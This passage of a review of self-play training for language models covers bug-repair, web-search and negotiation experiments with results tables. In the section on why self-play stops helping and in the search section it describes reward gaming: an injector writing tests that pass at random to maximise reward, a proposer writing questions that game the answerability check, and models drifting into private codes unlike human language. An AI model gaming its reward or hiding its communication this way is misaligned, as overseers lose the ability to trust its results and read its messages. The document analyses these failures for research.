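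A second model, Qwen3.6-35B, repaired 17 of the 47 impossible-looking bugs at least once in four attempts. Liang and colleagues used this model as a teacher whose weights never changed. The student first imitates the teacher's successful repairs of bugs that the student never fixes itself. It then practises on bugs that it fixes sometimes, but less often than the teacher does. The injector earns a reward for either kind of bug. The main runs also began with examples from a larger model, Kimi K3.

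| Training | SWE-Bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with the teacher's repairs added | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| Imitation of a teacher, without self-play | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| The teacher itself | 38.5% | 42.1% |

TerminalBench evaluates work in a computer's command line, which was not part of the training. Imitation alone improved scores on software repair but not on TerminalBench, which suggests that practice contributed something that carried over. Self-play without a teacher added only 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, about as much as scores vary between evaluation runs.

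That is far below the 7.8 points that Wei and colleagues reported on the same benchmark. Wei's team started from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, whereas Liang and colleagues started from a finished coding model and used only 101 source issues. As with the text games in SPIRAL, self-play may have helped most where the starting model had the most unused ability. The amount of training may also explain part of the difference, since Wei and colleagues ran each experiment on 512 processors.

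The teacher didn't have to be stronger overall. Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, which solved 192 of 688 tasks, while the untrained student solved 195. After one round, the student solved 208, including 25 that neither model had solved before. Some of these may be luck, because a model's results vary between runs and the net gain of 13 tasks is only about two percentage points. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn from a partner that, unlike an exact copy, succeeds on different tasks.

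Practice on more source issues helped mainly with similar work. With 101, 400 and 1,000 source issues, the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro were 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3%. On TerminalBench they were 17.5%, 17.7% and 16.1%.

### Why more self-play can stop helping

Wei and colleagues expect enough self-play in two-player zero-sum games such as chess to lead to superhuman skill, given sufficient computation and a large enough network. They show that this doesn't hold for a contest between an injector, which plants bugs, and a solver, which repairs them. Their scheme, like Absolute Zero's, gives the injector the highest average reward when the solver repairs a bug about a quarter of the time. An injector that can edit the tests could write one that passes at random a quarter of the time, whatever the code does. It would earn the maximum average reward indefinitely, and the solver would have nothing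 to learn. Requiring tests to give the same result twice doesn't prevent this, because a test can compute a random-looking but repeatable result from the text of the code.

An injector with less freedom can still get stuck on one type of problem. For example, if long multiplication is hard for the solver, a proposer can keep adding digits as the solver improves, so the solver never practises anything else. Wei and colleagues call this the tunnel-vision challenger.

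These strategies are theoretical, and a model might never find them. But because of them, Wei and colleagues recommend limiting self-play, basing it on varied real projects, and keeping the injector close to its original instructions. That weakens the premise that continued self-play keeps producing progress. AlphaZero's designers had no reason to limit either player, because the best strategy for each side was also good chess.

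### Searching the web

Web search gives a model longer tasks with short answers that are fairly easy to mark. In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the proposer starts with a known answer, such as a person's name, searches a collection of Wikipedia pages, and writes a question with that answer. The question enters training only if the model can answer it from the pages the proposer found. The solver must then find the answer by searching.

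The proposer could exploit this check. After reading five biographies, for example, it could ask who was born earliest, which is easy to answer with those five pages and impossible without them. Lu and colleagues therefore mixed unrelated pages into the check. Adding four such pages raised the average on multi-step questions from 38.2% to 41.6%, but adding seven lowered it below the result with none.

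Averaged over seven question-answering tests, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 22.3% to 48.7% when training started from the base model, and from 41.5% to 49.5% when it started from the instruction-tuned version. Search-R1, which had already been trained to search, gained only 1.8 points. Training both roles mattered, since the instruction-tuned model reached only 44.2% when just the solver learned and 41.7% when just the proposer learned. Lu and colleagues describe the method as free of supervision, but the known answers came from public training sets, and a language model judged the results.

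*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) dropped the preset answers. Its proposer starts from a document, follows links between facts in other documents, and writes a question that takes the whole chain to answer. A copy of the original model with fixed weights grades the answers.

When the proposer was rewarded for questions of medium difficulty, its questions became shallower during training, until the solver could answer them with two or three searches. Tan and colleagues instead based the reward on the number of searches in the shortest successful attempt, which kept that number at eight to ten. They also penalised opening too many documents, because the model had begun to reread pages. On BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, their 9-billion-parameter model scored 30.1% before training, 45.2% after plain self-play and 60.2% with all the changes.

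All the training took place in an offline collection of about 15 million documents, which allowed a test of transfer to the live web.

| Model | BrowseComp-Plus, before | After | Average of five live-web tests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.1% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.5% | 72.3% | 50.6% | 60.6% |

Both models improved on every live-web test, by an average of ten points. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that skill can carry over from a practice environment to a less controlled one. But a judge can still compare the answers on these tests with a reference, so the results don't show whether the agent could write a good report on a question with no single answer.

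Tool use shows a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues report that SPADE also raised scores on a test of calling software functions over several turns, by 10.3 points for a 4-billion-weight model and 5.7 for the 30-billion one. Transfer to more distant tasks is uneven. In the *CompassPlay* experiments, practice on code with Absolute Zero's reward raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 67% to 77%. Accuracy on AMC23, a set of competition problems, barely changed, from 45% to about 44%.

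None of the models trained in these experiments had more than about 32 billion weights. Staff at Meta and Alibaba ran some of the experiments, but the results don't show how either company trains its commercial models.

### Work without a score

Each of these systems could score an attempt within minutes or hours. Much important work has no comparably quick way to score attempts, and different fields lack different parts of the self-play loop.

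| Part | Running an organisation | Negotiating | Choosing research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Rivals and customers who differ from the learner | A copy can take the other side, but people behave differently | None |
| Simulator | None that covers staff, customers and markets | Easy for the conversation, hard for people's reactions | None for research that needs new experiments |
| Win signal | Late, partial and disputed | Clear only if each side's interests have known values | Often years late, and a matter of judgement |
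| Supply of tasks | Few cases, each different | Easy to generate | Easy to generate, hard to tell good from bad |
| Improvement step | No way to replay a decision | Works where the deal has a score | More thought helps, but nothing checks the result |

An organisation lacks nearly all the conditions that make self-play work in Go. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of 4.9 million games in its three-day run. A manager who got one clear result per quarter would need more than a million years to get that many, and each result would also depend on the economy, competitors and luck. A company can use profit as a score, but a manager can raise this year's profit by neglecting maintenance. A school or a ministry has no such figure.

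So far, developers have separated out the parts of open-ended work that they can simulate, as in tests with simulated customers and SPADE's small databases with made-up user requests. In these simulations, a program or a judge can tell whether the agent booked the appointment or refunded the right order. People still decide which requests the organisation should accept and what counts as handling them well.

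Negotiation has more of what self-play needs. Two copies of a model can bargain as often as a developer likes, and SPIRAL included a simple trading game with numerical payoffs. But self-play still lacks an opponent that behaves like a person. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so two copies trained on money alone could settle on splitting ten coins nine to one. People often reject such offers as unfair. If they accept nine-to-one splits 30% of the time and six-to-four splits 95% of the time, the proposer earns an average of 2.7 coins from the first offer and 5.7 from the second.

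Language adds to the problem. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that learned to communicate with each other developed codes that were effective but unlike human language. They expect the same of a language model after long self-play, even if it starts with fluent English, because a private shorthand can be more efficient. They recommend continuing to train such a model on current human writing. Cicero also relied on human data, and it remains the strongest example of negotiation with real people in this line of work. But unlike Diplomacy, most negotiations don't have a winner, and a supplier who wins every concession this year may lose the customer next year.

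Choosing research questions is most like the proposer's job, which is hard to score. Developers have rewarded proposers for the difficulty of their questions, their novelty and their effect on the solver's weights. These rewards measure what a question does for a model in training, whereas a scientist cares about what the answer would reveal about the world. A researcher rewarded for questions that are hard but answerable could behave like the tunnel-vision challenger, calculating the same number to one more decimal place each year. CompassPlay steers its coding proposer towards useful problems, but only because people chose the reference set that defines "useful".

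Even a proof checker, which can confirm a mathematical answer at once, can't rank two true theorems by importance. Capability amplification could help by calling a model many times to criticise each proposed question, but the combined judgement would have no outside check. Citations and prizes provide a delayed check on past choices, though they also reflect fashion. They apply only to questions that somebody pursued, so when a laboratory spends three years on one question, nobody finds out what the one it rejected would have produced.
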